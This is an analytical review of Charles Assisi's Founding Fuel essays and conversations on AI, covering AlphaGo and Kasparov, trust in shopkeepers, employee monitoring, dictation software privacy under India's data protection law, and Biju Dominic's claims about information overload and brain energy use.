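# Charles Assisi's Founding Fuel essays and conversations on AI and business

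## Charles Assisi and his earlier writing on AI

Charles Assisi is an Indian business journalist and a co-founder of Founding Fuel, an online publication on business and leadership. When he was in his late twenties, the German media house Vogel Burda made him editor of *CHIP*, the technology magazine with which it entered India. According to his Founding Fuel profile, he was then national technology editor and national business editor at the *Times of India*, and later managing editor of *Forbes India* at its launch and editor of its sister title, *ForbesLife India*. He co-wrote *The Aadhaar Effect*, a book named after India's biometric identity system, and writes a column for the *Hindustan Times*. He has degrees in economics and finance, and writes about AI as a user and a reporter.

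Assisi founded Founding Fuel with Indrajit Gupta, another veteran journalist, and CS Swaminathan, a former president of Pearson's online learning venture. *Editor's Note* (Gupta and Assisi, 2026) describes three activities that support one another: publishing articles, running learning programmes for firms and institutions, and bringing business leaders together at meetings. The articles are open to everyone, and some readers choose to pay to support them. *Designing for Signal*, by Assisi and Shrinath V, discusses the rebuilt website, which now leads readers from an essay to related courses and meetings. Assisi therefore writes for people who run companies, some of which are potential clients for his own firm.

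Little of Assisi's work is about AI. A list of thirty of his contributions to Founding Fuel covers subjects from a biryani chain to the swimmer Michael Phelps, and includes one piece on why he would like a Neuralink brain implant. Other contributors, including Sundeep Waslekar and Kavi Arasu, wrote most of the articles on AI strategy that the site collects under *Artificial Intelligence*. Assisi's pieces there are two columns from 2017. He returned to the subject in 2026 with an essay on dictation software and a conversation with the author Biju Dominic.

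### Kasparov, AlphaGo and a missing tail

In October 2017 the journal *Nature* published a paper on a new version of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go. This version had learned the game without studying any human games. Assisi was stunned, and on the night of Diwali he finished *AlphaGo versus Kasparov, Puchu and Champu*. Puchu and Champu are his names for his two young daughters. (Founding Fuel doesn't date the essay, but Diwali and the *Nature* paper place it in that month.) He was frightened by the singularity, the hypothesis that technical progress will change civilisation in ways nobody can imagine. He pictured algorithms becoming better than his daughters at anything they can do, making them redundant.

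His case against this comes mostly from Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue, and his book *Deep Thinking*. Kasparov starts from Picasso's remark that computers are useless because they can only give answers. An answer ends the inquiry, he argues, whereas people go on to new questions. He likes the joke in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* in which a computer works for seven and a half million years, announces "forty-two", and points out that nobody had known what the question was. Kasparov then partly concedes the point by quoting Dave Ferrucci, who worked on IBM's Watson and thinks computers do know how to ask questions but don't know which ones are important.

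Assisi compares all this with his younger daughter, then in kindergarten, who wanted to know why the neighbourhood dog has a tail and she does not. He concludes that, by Picasso's standard, her intelligence is "infinitely superior" to that of the most powerful machine.

The strong form of the claim about questions has not lasted well. Kasparov (2017) ended an article for *Fortune* that September by calling the search for new directions for AI a job that no machine can ever do. By late 2026 AI systems propose hypotheses, design and run experiments to test them, and do a growing share of the research at the leading AI laboratories. Ferrucci's weaker version holds up better, because current systems are erratic at judging which line of work is worth pursuing or which of many results matters, and people still set many of the problems. But a firm should not plan on that gap staying the same. The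 tail doesn't help Assisi much here either, since a delightful question is not obviously an important one in Ferrucci's sense.

Kasparov's other example was the sentence "the chicken is too hot to eat", which could describe a sick bird or a dinner that needs to cool. He wrote that no person would mistake the speaker's meaning, because the context makes it clear. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. Present-day LLMs handle this sentence easily and will explain both readings if asked, so it is no longer an example of something machines cannot do.

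That leaves empathy. Assisi's daughter took her question to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and got links to songs with titles like *Where is my tail?* When she called it a dirty Siri, it replied "That's what I reckoned", and she cried harder. Assisi asked Siri for a hug, and it replied that this might be beyond its abilities at the moment. He then picked his daughter up himself, and writes that his job "was not going anywhere".

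Much of this scene reflects the limits of 2017 software, which matched her words to video titles. A chatbot today would explain the tailbone to a small child kindly, and more accurately than her father did. He had told her that her monkey ancestors kept tripping over their tails once they walked upright, so their bodies stopped growing them. A chatbot still couldn't replace the hug, but that is because she wanted her father, which has little to do with intelligence. A child's need for a parent is no evidence about whether an employer will need that child in twenty years, so the essay doesn't answer the fear Assisi began with, that people will be outdone at whatever they can do.

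Some of Assisi's supporting evidence is weak. He asserts that Deep Blue won "because the rules were broken" without offering evidence. He also reports Kasparov's more important concession that, in a fair contest, Kasparov would have held out for another three to five years at most. In the same passage about chess, Assisi names AlphaGo as an engine that no reigning champion can match, but AlphaGo plays Go. He also worries that the best minds in computing are working to capture his daughters' attention, and he cites an average of a little over two hours spent on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, WhatsApp and YouTube. The figure comes from Moment, an app on his phone, and presumably describes people who chose to install it.

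### The bookseller, the phone shop and the grocer

By *Man versus machine*, which Founding Fuel dates to 14 November 2017, Assisi had moved from what machines can think to whom people trust. He was not opposed to the technology, and had just used AI to help bring his heart rate down to 72 beats a minute and written a breathless column about Amazon. The subheading describes AI as a force for good that "ought to be deliberately dissed" at times, and he argues this through a series of examples involving shopkeepers.

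The first two sold books in Mumbai. Mr Shanbhag of the Strand Book Store knew what each regular liked and what a poor student could afford. R Sriram, who founded the Crossword chain with his wife Anita, labelled certain books "Sriram Recommends" without adding a review, and customers trusted him. When Assisi rang to ask why it had worked, Sriram explained that he too had grown up saving for books and knew how much a bad choice cost. He read at least 500 titles to choose 100. The same sympathy shaped the shop, which had a café, no pressure to buy, and aisles wide enough that men had no excuse to brush against women. He said the recommended books brought in at least 15% of sales.

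Sriram concluded from this that people trust people, not algorithms. AI does a good job, he said, but people have to get it started. He cited Amazon, which by his figure paid $150 million for Goodreads, a site of readers' opinions, and Apple Music, which uses both software and human curators. An algorithm can nudge customers toward more of what they have bought before, but he thought it could not urge them, in a human tone, to try something unfamiliar.

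That last limit no longer applies. An LLM needs no purchase history, can recommend a book from well outside a reader's habits, and can argue for it in whatever tone the reader likes. Very large numbers of people now take advice from chatbots, which is hard to reconcile with Sriram's rule as he stated it. But the software doesn't have his stake in the recommendation. He had read the book, and his name was on the cover, so a dull book would reflect badly on him. The 15% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is one founder's recollection over the phone and some of those books would have sold anyway. Sriram also chose his titles partly from the store's sales data, so even his stamp combined data and judgment.

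Assisi's next example is a young man at a shop called Krishna Mobile Store. Assisi needed headphones, and Amazon kept confusing him with more choices. The young man recommended one Philips model at 550 rupees without hesitating. Assisi found it on Amazon for 312 and told him, and the young man sold it to him for 400 with a promise to replace it over the counter. Assisi lists what the extra 80-odd rupees bought him: a plain opinion, a chance to try a pair on, an honest best offer, an offer to look for other things he might need, and a bond. He writes that "AI isn't designed to match that yet".

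An AI assistant in 2026 can give a frank opinion and search for products, but a customer still needs a shop to try on headphones or exchange a broken pair on the spot. The price fell by 150 rupees only after Assisi held up his phone, so the algorithm was partly responsible for the honesty behind the bond.

His best case is Kanjilal, who runs the neighbourhood grocery. Kanjilal delivers a single loaf on credit and lets the account run for months when the family is short, because he has watched their spending, hears the gossip, and is sure that Assisi will pay. Assisi thinks Kanjilal judges credit better than the algorithms at CIBIL, the Indian credit bureau. Software has closed part of this gap too, since a lender can now spot a lean month in bank transactions and offer credit at an online checkout. But Kanjilal is risking his own money, so he can bend a rule for one household without asking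 anybody. One customer who always pays isn't enough to show how well he judges credit. Assisi also remarks, fondly, that he knows nothing about Kanjilal while Kanjilal knows everything about him, a complaint people usually make about technology companies.

Assisi hedges nearly every claim with "yet" or "at least as things are now", and near the end he writes that he doesn't know the answers, so it would be unfair to treat the essay as a prediction. In the summary above the essay, Founding Fuel drops the hedge and promises business leaders a kind of trust "that AI cannot replicate". Assisi's own conclusion is more personal. He writes that he occasionally switches off from technology because he otherwise risks disappearing down a rabbit hole, and that he is about to leave on an overnight trip with his school friends.

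### A primer that GPT-4 mostly wrote

Six years later, the 17 November 2023 edition of the weekend newsletter *FF Life* carried Assisi's byline, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading LLM, produced nearly all of the text and the pictures. Assisi thought up the questions a newcomer would ask, set the output to "precise", requested light humour and citations, checked the passages that had citations, and made minor edits. When *FF Life* recommended the piece again in February 2025, the editors attributed its advice to "He (the AI?)".

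The primer's central comparison is useful for beginners. It likens a search engine to a librarian who hands over a stack of books, and a chatbot to a personal librarian who reads them, reports back and takes follow-up questions. It also describes the chatbot as an assistant that can translate, summarise and, through add-on programs, schedule. The primer discusses made-up answers frankly. The model reproduces patterns without checking them against the truth, some of its training text is wrong, and it states guesses as confidently as facts, so readers should verify anything important.

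Assisi missed several errors when he checked the text. The chatbot is called "ChatAI" in some places and ChatGPT, its real name, in others. LLM is expanded as "Language Model", without the word "Large". The text also describes the image generator DALL·E as consulting a vast database of pictures, but such a program learns from pictures in training and does not look them up afterwards. Assisi had checked the parts with citations, while mistakes like these occur in the explanations connecting them, where a model seldom cites anything and a newcomer is least able to notice errors. A manager who lets staff draft with AI should expect mistakes in the same places.

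The primer is also dated because it names Bard as a rival, which Google has since renamed Gemini, and describes a personal librarian that only answers, while current systems carry out long tasks on their own. Assisi gives his opinion only in the introduction, where he calls the technology an ally that amplifies what people do and says that ignoring it is "living in denial". It would be a mistake to quote the later passage on regulation, with its comparison to traffic laws, as his view.

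### Watching people who work from home

Assisi's most practical piece for employers, *What employers don't know about employee monitoring*, barely mentions AI. Founding Fuel published it on 11 April 2020, during India's first Covid lockdown. A month earlier, Vineet Jain, managing director of the group that owns the *Times of India*, had written on Twitter that he looked forward to cameras and real-time measurement that would stop employees cheating. Demand for monitoring software then jumped. One programmer in Bengaluru told the *Times of India* that she double-checked that her webcam was off each time she fed her baby.

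K Ramkumar, a former executive director of ICICI Bank, makes the economic argument. A camera can show that a guard is at his post but not whether he is daydreaming, and somebody has to watch the footage. Ramkumar says a listener would need to be cleverer than the speakers to follow a conversation and flag what is wrong with it, and no firm can hire enough such people. He calls such monitoring "economically stupid". At the bank, he replaced leave tracking with an honour code, under which the bank took sick employees at their word and sacked anyone it caught lying. He says nobody abused the code in fourteen years.

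LLMs have removed much of the cost that Ramkumar expected to deter employers from surveillance. Software now transcribes calls, summarises them and flags passages for a manager for a tiny fraction of a supervisor's wage. EPIC's *Worker Privacy*, a briefing from an American privacy group, lists AI among the developments that have greatly increased employers' ability to monitor people, at work and outside it. A firm that avoided surveillance in 2020 only because of the expense no longer has that reason. Ramkumar's other point still holds, because a transcript is still poor evidence of whether someone is doing good work. His honour code is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a bank that has stopped checking sick leave will not find much abuse of it. Assisi goes further than his interviewees and tells employers that "all research" shows cameras and listening devices do not work, but he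 cites no such study.

Prasanto K Roy, a technology policy consultant, would track results, such as the number of calls an agent handles, and use cameras only in rare cases. He had let an employer monitor his own phone once he was satisfied that no human could see the data. That was a reasonable assurance in 2020, but it is weaker now that software can interpret messages and send a summary to a manager.

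The interviewees disagree about whether a home can be treated like an office. Swarnima, an employment lawyer at the firm Trilegal, says she could argue that a work computer's camera at home is no different from a camera in the office. Roy accepts this only where the employer has paid to turn a room into a real extension of the office. He describes an American technology company that covered the costs of working from home so that staff could have a quiet, air-conditioned room and enough household help.

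The legal advice comes from Rahul Matthan, a partner at Trilegal and author of *Privacy 3.0*. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right, and Matthan concludes that owning a laptop does not entitle a firm to read an employee's financial or medical data on it. The firm needs express consent, even if it suspects embezzlement. That was the position in April 2020, but the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 provides for some processing for employment purposes without consent, so a firm needs newer advice. In the United States, the rules vary by state. Fortune (2026) reports that New York, Connecticut, Delaware and Maine require employers to tell workers about monitoring, and that Maine also restricts visual monitoring in workers' homes.

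Matthan's ethical point depends less on the statute. He says frightened people will sign whatever their employer puts in front of them and resent it once the fear has passed. Fortune gives a small example in its interview with Anaya, a teacher whose school could read the comments she exchanged with students through its online learning system. A colleague printed them out and criticised her tone, and some months later the school did not renew her contract. She does not know whether the two were connected, but she said the experience had left her "quite paranoid".

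## Dictation software, private thought and trust

In 2017 Assisi argued for sometimes refusing AI. Nine years later he promised his team that he would dictate a whole essay, *When Thinking Starts Making Noise*, using speech-to-text software, which now often uses AI to tidy the transcribed words. He gave up partway and typed most of the essay, which Founding Fuel published on 29 May 2026.

Assisi had always liked the idea of dictation, and remembers an editor who could dictate a front-page story without pausing. Earlier tools such as Siri and Otter handled Indian accents poorly. Then a friend told him about Wispr Flow, an AI dictation app, and within days he was pacing the room and talking to his laptop.

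Assisi begins his argument with what he calls friction, the resistance of typing. Typing slows thought just enough for a writer to edit almost without noticing. Speech is faster, so the software captures a thought before the speaker has had time to discipline it. Assisi's dictated passages were longer and looser than his typed ones, and occasionally livelier. Sometimes he discovered his argument halfway through a sentence, and sometimes an idea that had seemed intelligent in his head no longer did once he said it aloud. An unnamed founder who dictates almost everything, from investor notes to internal memos, told him, "Typing felt like manufacturing. Talking felt like thinking." That is close to the opposite of Assisi's own conclusion, and he doesn't try to reconcile the two.

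He also noticed that he was whispering, even when alone. Once, while dictating something personal, he heard someone elsewhere in the house, lowered his voice and then stopped. He calls keyboards "privacy technologies" because a person sitting three feet from a typist cannot tell a resignation letter from a grocery order. He most wanted privacy for half-formed ideas, so that he could try them out and abandon them without anyone hearing. More than once he caught himself editing before he spoke, which is in tension with his first point, that dictation lets him speak before caution sets in.

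Assisi's last worry is that recorded speech lasts. Conversation used to vanish, unlike writing, but now even muttered complaints and abandoned sentences can be recorded and searched. He ends by resolving to dictate when he wants to get rough ideas out of his head, and to type when each sentence has to build on the one before.

### Does friction improve writing?

The most direct experiments date from the 1970s, when the psychologist John Gould, at IBM, asked people to compose one-page letters by writing and by dictating. Gould and Boies (1978), in *Writing, dictating, and speaking letters*, reported that novices learned within a few hours to dictate as fast and as well as they wrote, although they did not believe they were doing so well. Outside raters judged the quality of the letters (Gould and Boies, *How Authors Think about Their Writing, Dictating, and Speaking*, 1978). Planning took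 about two-thirds of the time with either method.

For *How experts dictate* (1978), Gould gave the same tasks to eight male executives with long experience of dictation. They dictated 20 to 65% faster than they wrote, far below the 500% gain that top speaking and handwriting speeds would allow. On complex letters they were no faster than the novices. Gould concluded that composing is the fundamental skill and the method matters much less.

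These results count against Assisi, because the letters were no worse without the friction. They also count against the slogan "Talk 4x faster" on Wispr's website, since people spend most of their time on a letter deciding what to put in it. But a one-page letter is much easier to hold in the head than an essay. Gould's writers also wrote by hand, and the people dictating could not watch their words appear on a screen. Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz later simulated a "listening typewriter", which was closer to present-day software, though some versions recognised only 1,000 or 5,000 words. They found that people could compose letters with some versions at least as well as by handwriting or ordinary dictation, even on first use.

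The best evidence for friction comes from experiments that slowed people's typing. In *Effects of Disfluency in Writing*, Medimorec and Risko asked 103 students to type a 500-word story, about half of them with one hand, which nearly doubled the time between keystrokes. The one-handed typists used a more varied vocabulary and rarer words. The effect appeared again when 117 other students wrote argumentative essays of the same length, but it mostly disappeared in 300-word stories, perhaps because the students had too little time to get used to typing that way. The follow-up, *Disfluency effects on lexical selection*, instead added a small delay between keystrokes and again found more sophisticated vocabulary. This suggests that the extra time was responsible, as Assisi would expect.

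Assisi wants the keyboard for structure, though, and richer vocabulary doesn't necessarily mean better structure. Software scored these essays, and no human judged whether they were better. In the longer essays, the one-handed typists also repeated fewer words from one sentence to the next, which the software counts as weaker cohesion. Human markers often give such essays higher grades, so this isn't necessarily a fault. In *The process-disruption hypothesis*, researchers looked for links between how fluently people typed individual words and the quality of their content and rhetoric. They found evidence for one of twelve possible effects.

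Assisi's description of speech as less cautious is better supported. Berger, Rocklage and Packard (2021), in *Expression Modalities*, asked 172 people to give an opinion of a restaurant, some by typing and some by speaking into a microphone. The researchers then scored the most emotional word in each typed response or transcript on a nine-point scale of emotionality. Speakers averaged 5.50 and writers 5.06. People who disliked a restaurant tended to call it "awful" when they spoke and "mediocre" when they wrote.

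In another experiment, the researchers told half of the 204 participants to think for a few moments before starting. The pause lowered the speakers' score from 6.43 to 6.04, about the same as the writers', but made no significant difference to the writers. Assisi allows for this in passing when he says that speech outruns discipline "unless you learn to talk slowly and deliberately". The experiment suggests that this takes less learning than he implies. A manager who stops to think before dictating may get much of the restraint that Assisi attributes to typing, at least in a short message.

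There is less research on AI dictation itself. In *Rambler in the Wild*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people to keep diaries while they wrote by speech with help from an LLM, and looked for themes in what they reported. This kind of study can show how people use a tool, but not whether they would have written better by typing.

Many people now dictate instructions to AI systems as well as prose for human readers. For *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers rewrote test questions to resemble either transcribed speech or mistyped text, and measured how much accuracy five models lost. The worst speech-like change reduced accuracy about four times as much as the worst typing error. The loose structure of conversation did more harm than fillers such as "um", and prepared speech did about half as much harm as conversational speech. Assisi's rule therefore works for instructions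 too, since a rambling request is more likely to get a wrong answer.

### What Wispr Flow collects

Assisi's main source on privacy is Ben Butterworth, who came to depend on dictation after repetitive strain injuries and arm surgery, and then built his own dictation app, DuckType. Butterworth told Assisi that some software seemed able to capture what was on the screen as well as what the user said, and that some companies treated people's conversations casually. He called parts of the industry "user hostile". Butterworth sells a competing product, so he gains when people distrust his rivals, but Assisi does not mention this conflict of interest. Assisi also does not name the products Butterworth was criticising, or check whether the complaint applies to the one Assisi himself uses.

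Wispr's own documents confirm the part about screens. Wispr (2024) told users that Flow gathered "what's on your screen" whenever they activated it on a computer. According to Wispr's *Data Controls* (2026), the app now always uses the name of the program and the text around the cursor, which help it choose a tone and punctuate. A feature called Context Awareness can also take relevant text from the rest of the window. Wispr's *Privacy Policy* (2026) describes the feature as optional, but it is on by default on desktop computers, according to Wispr's *Security Overview*. The app does not read password fields on Mac and Windows, according to Wispr's *Privacy Mode & Data Retention* (2026).

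The rules on storage have changed more. In 2024 Wispr promised to keep nothing on its servers unless a user chose to share it. Wispr's *Manage data sharing, cloud storage and local history* (2026) describes two switches that the app had by November 2026. One lets the company use a customer's dictation to improve its models, and the other stores audio, transcripts and history on its servers. Both are normally on by default. Turning off one leaves the other on, and signing out turns storage back on.

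Even with both off, the audio still goes to the cloud for transcription, and Wispr receives details such as the app, the web address, the time and the number of words. Model training is off for everyone on the Enterprise plan, while on the smaller Teams and Pro plans each employee decides whether to allow it.

Letterly, which sells a rival app, says in its *Wispr Flow Review* that Wispr's chief technology officer apologised after a Reddit thread about privacy went viral, partly because the company had banned the user who first raised the matter. Wispr then made its settings and policies clearer, according to Letterly. The current documents explain in detail what happens to a recording, but a customer who accepts the defaults now shares more than Wispr promised in its 2024 policy.

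Assisi's description of machines that "begin listening continuously" overstates what a dictation app does, because Flow's dictation starts when the user activates it. The description better fits Wispr's newer AI note-taker. *Wispr Flow launches an AI note-taker that works without joining calls* (Mangalam, 2026) describes a Mac version that records a call without appearing in the list of participants. In November the company extended it to in-person conversations on the iPhone, according to Releasebot's *Wispr Flow Release Notes* (2026). Wispr stores these transcripts and summaries in its cloud and offers no way to opt out, so one person's choice of software affects everyone in the room.

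An app that transcribes on the user's own computer avoids much of this. Bharat Bhavnasi offers a free one for the Mac, SleekVoice, which he says keeps the user's voice on the machine. Colleagues within earshot can still overhear the user. In *The future of work sounds like whispering to your computer*, Ghoshal (2026) imagines open-plan offices where people murmur at their desks, so Assisi's habit may become common. Typing, which Assisi praises, hides a draft from the person at the next desk but not from an employer with monitoring software on the laptop.

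His claim that machines "do not naturally forget" is harder to reconcile with his earlier essay, *What happens to our data after we die?*, which draws on a podcast interview with the sociologist Carl Öhman. Öhman argues that data lasts only while somebody will pay to store it. He thinks companies may one day erase the records of people in Africa or South Asia first, because they expect to earn less from them. The two essays describe different risks to a firm. A vendor may keep a careless remark for years, but it may also shut down or change its terms, and the firm could then lose a transcript it needs.

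### Dictating under India's data protection law

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act covers digital data about identifiable people. When a lawyer dictates a note on a client's takeover bid, the Act protects what she says about the health, money or conduct of the people involved. It does not protect the bid price, which is a matter for the contract and professional duties of confidence.

The firm decides why it needs that data, so under the Act it is responsible for the data even when a vendor processes it. It must have a contract with the vendor. It also needs either the person's consent, given after a clear notice, or another ground listed in the Act, such as using information for the purpose for which a client volunteered it. Once the data has served its purpose, the firm must erase it and make the vendor erase it too, unless another law requires them to keep it. The Act allows transfers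 abroad except where the government restricts them, so sending audio to Wispr in the United States is not in itself a breach.

The government's rules of November 2025 require a firm to protect the data with measures such as encryption, control who can see it, keep access logs for a year, and write security duties into its contracts with vendors. After a breach, the firm must tell the people affected and the Data Protection Board without delay, and send the Board a fuller report within 72 hours. The penalty for poor security can reach ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees). Most of these duties are due to begin in May 2027.

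Training models on dictated material is the hardest practice to justify. A client who describes a divorce to a lawyer shares the details for the case, not to improve a dictation company's software. On the smaller Wispr plans, compliance could depend on whether each junior has found the right setting.

### A staff appraisal

Suppose a manager on Wispr's Pro plan, with the default settings, dictates an annual appraisal into her firm's HR form. If she does it at her desk, colleagues nearby can hear the name and the verdict, and one of them may be the person she is appraising. In a closed room, nobody overhears her, and she can decide what she thinks and which incidents support it before she starts recording.

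When she starts to speak, her voice goes to Wispr's servers along with the text around her cursor. Context Awareness may add other text from the window, which on an HR form could include last year's rating. The software then edits the transcript. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (Hua, 2026) lists, among the hazards of AI dictation, an LLM hiding a speech recogniser's mistake. If she says that someone has "not met" his targets and the software transcribes it as "now met", the result will be a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning and no visible sign of the error.

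Next she reads the draft, deletes a remark that the man is hopeless with clients, and types two examples with dates in its place. Wispr still has the remark as audio and text, and may use both, along with her corrections, to train its models. If she clicks thumbs down to report the misheard word, she sends the company data from that session, which its staff may review.

If she had turned both switches off beforehand, her voice would still have gone to the cloud, but Wispr would have kept the recording only if she reported it. The Act's provision for employment purposes probably covers the appraisal, but it seems unlikely to cover training Wispr's models. Under Assisi's rule, she would dictate her rough recollections of the year and type the judgment. She would be wise to leave the man's name out of the dictation.

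## Two conversations on judgment and trust in numbers

Assisi's next piece on AI after the dictation essay was a 23-minute recorded conversation with Biju Dominic about Dominic's new book, *MicroStimuli*. Dominic spent seventeen years in advertising and in 2007 co-founded Final Mile, a consultancy that tries to change people's behaviour. Assisi had just praised the keyboard for making writers edit themselves, and Dominic complains that AI leaves too little out.

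An extract from the book gives the argument in Dominic's own words. Most of the figures come from the summary that accompanies the recording, Founding Fuel's *The 20-Watt Brain vs. The Megawatt LLM*, which gives no sources for them.

### What to leave out

Dominic (2026) argues in *Why More Information Won't Make Better Decisions* that more output from AI won't necessarily improve people's decisions. He writes that most decisions replay earlier ones and take seconds or less. People rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts for deciding without weighing all the information, and he considers this efficient. If someone asks a chatbot what to do about a cold and gets something like a PhD thesis, most of the answer will go to waste.

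He wants AI to practise exformation instead. The Danish science writer Tor Nørretranders introduced the word in his book *The User Illusion*. It means what a speaker leaves out because the listener already knows it. For example, a shopkeeper in Pune might ring her sweet supplier and say "same as last Diwali". She doesn't mention the quantities, the boxes or the delivery date, but he knows them because he handled last year's order.

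Dominic's example is Gandhi's charkha, or spinning wheel. Indians who saw Gandhi spin already knew that British mills had undercut Indian weavers and that wearing homespun cloth meant refusing to buy from those mills, so the wheel could remind them of this at a glance. To anyone who doesn't know this history, it is a device for making thread. The symbol worked because years of speeches and campaigning had taught Indians what it meant, and a company that replaces a forty-page policy with a symbol will not get the same effect.

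Dominic also uses "exformation" for the work of cutting, and he says chatbots don't do it. That is out of date, since a user can ask for two sentences and get them. Choosing what to cut is harder, because the chatbot may not have information about what the reader already knows. The head of a dairy who asks whether to buy a second chilling plant doesn't need to hear why milk goes sour, but she may need to hear that the subsidy in her plan has expired. Leaving that out would be worse than giving her a long answer.

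His argument is also narrower than Founding Fuel's headline, which says AI's avalanche of information is failing human decision-making in general. In the extract, he says people are unlikely to read pages of material for "day-to-day routine decisions", which is hard to dispute. But for a larger decision, such as choosing a factory site, a board can take a month and pay people to read the material.

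### Watts and watt-hours

Founding Fuel contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the "up to 200,000 watts" that AlphaGo used to beat Go grandmaster Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo chose moves by searching through possible continuations and could not generate text, so the comparison is not evidence about the "megawatt LLM" in the headline.

The figure of 200,000 watts is also doubtful. Mattheij made much the same comparison in *Another Way Of Looking At Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, a week after the match. He assumed 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips at 200 watts each, and arrived at about a million watts, although those inputs multiply to 440,000. Malik (2018) quoted estimates by Kaushik Roy of Purdue University, who gave AlphaGo 300,000 watts and IBM's Watson 200,000. The figure may come from someone confusing the two machines, though nothing proves it.

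DeepMind's account suggests that all these numbers are too high. In its 2017 *Nature* paper on AlphaGo Zero, the version that had alarmed Assisi, the company said the program that beat Lee ran on 48 of Google's specialised AI chips. AlphaGo Zero ran on four and beat that program 100 games to nil.

A bigger problem is that watts measure the rate of energy use, while the total energy a task takes, in watt-hours, also depends on how long it lasts. The first game against Lee took about three and a half hours, according to Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol*. Over that time, a 20-watt brain uses 70 watt-hours and a 200,000-watt machine uses 700,000. The ratio stays at 10,000 to one because both played for the same length of time. An LLM, however, often finishes a task in seconds, and its hardware serves many people at once.

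Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text request to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. They counted cooling and idle machines but left out training. A 20-watt brain uses 0.24 watt-hours in 43 seconds. If a manager would need five minutes to write the same reply herself, her brain would use about 1.7 watt-hours, seven times as much as Gemini.

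The brain's energy use compares better with AI's on harder jobs. *TokWatt* (2026) is a database of energy estimates for AI tasks, but its figure for an agent, a system that carries out a long task on its own, comes from a single source. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured the energy an agent used to repair a software fault on a machine doing nothing else, which is an inefficient way to run an agent.

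| Task | Electricity | Time a 20-watt brain takes to use as much |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text request (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds |
| Answer from a reasoning model (*TokWatt*) | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes |
| One task given to an AI agent (*TokWatt*) | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours |
| One software repair, agent running alone (*Where Does the Energy Go?*) | 830 Wh | 41.5 hours |

*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) reports that, in a modelled mix of requests to leading LLMs, the most demanding 1% accounted for 22.6% of the electricity. The average electricity use per request therefore depends heavily on what people ask for.

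These comparisons understate the energy used on both sides, because they leave out the body and the lit office that the brain usually needs, as well as the energy spent on training the machine. The manager's brain will also use its 20 watts whether or not she delegates the reply. An answer that uses little energy may be wrong, which is one reason *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that energy per successful task may be a better measure. Dominic could be right about how people decide regardless of how much energy the brain uses.

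### Seventy-seven bits and 35,000 decisions

Founding Fuel says the brain processes 11 million bits of data, of which only 77 are conscious, but omits that these figures are per second. They match a table by the German physiologist Manfred Zimmermann, which Nørretranders reprinted in *The User Illusion*. Zimmermann estimated that the eyes can send the brain about 10 million bits a second and the skin about a million, with less from the other senses. He put conscious perception at 40 bits a second for sight, 30 for hearing, five for touch, and one each for taste and smell, a total of 77.

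These are rough estimates of capacity, and others differ widely. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), put the speed of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second and the input from the senses at around a billion. The Week (2026), reviewing Dominic's book, reports that a million times more information enters the brain than people process consciously, but 11 million divided by 77 is about 143,000. The general point still holds because the gap is enormous on any of these estimates.

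The evidence Founding Fuel uses doesn't show that 99.99% of cognitive processing and 35,000 decisions a day happen outside awareness. Much sensory input is like the pressure of a chair against the back, which people ignore. That they ignore it is not evidence that they choose a supplier without thinking.

The 35,000 decisions supposedly come at a rate of one every two seconds, which would take more than nineteen waking hours. Any such count also depends on what qualifies as a decision, since climbing a staircase could involve one or thirty.

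### Does more information help?

Experiments support Dominic better than these numbers do. Samantha Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Stevens Institute of Technology, found in 2023 that extra detail could make people's decisions worse. She told the institute that when people have the chance to overthink, "things go poorly", even if they asked for the information. She recommends simple explanations aimed at the decision at hand. In its account of the study, the institute suggests that a chatbot could pick out the information that matters to a particular person, which is close to what Dominic wants from AI.

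But the effect depends on who is deciding. The Psychologist describes experiments in which explanations of cause and effect made people with experience of a topic less accurate, perhaps because they began to doubt what they already knew. The explanations helped in made-up situations, such as a question about alien mind-reading. A long AI briefing might therefore help a new recruit more than a veteran.

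People are also poor judges of how much information they need. Chicago Booth's *Why people make up their minds sooner than they realize* reports that people expect to use more information than they do to make up their minds. Ed O'Brien, one of the researchers, adds that it is hard to know in advance when a lot of information is needed. That makes "leave more out" a risky rule for anyone designing an AI assistant, because an omitted detail will sometimes matter.

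Dominic also assumes that a person has to absorb the information, but an AI system can often do that itself. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published that month in *Science*, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, against 47% for the physicians. For problems like these, the limits of human attention are a reason to use a system that can take in more information than a doctor.

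Problems also arise when a person has to act on the advice. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do. The LLMs identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time when given the cases directly. People consulting the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever help they liked.

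People often left out symptoms that the model needed, and some failed to pick up a correct suggestion. These were bigger problems than the length of the answers. This is exformation going wrong, because each side omitted things that the other did not know. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing information. A firm that buys an AI adviser because of its test scores still needs to test it with the employees who will use it.

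### The ice-cream bell

Founding Fuel suggests that AI's next challenge may be to turn information into "micro-stimuli", simple and memorable cues that fit the way people decide. Dominic (2026), in *MicroStimuli*, uses the term more narrowly for a persuasive cue that works below awareness in the final second before someone acts.

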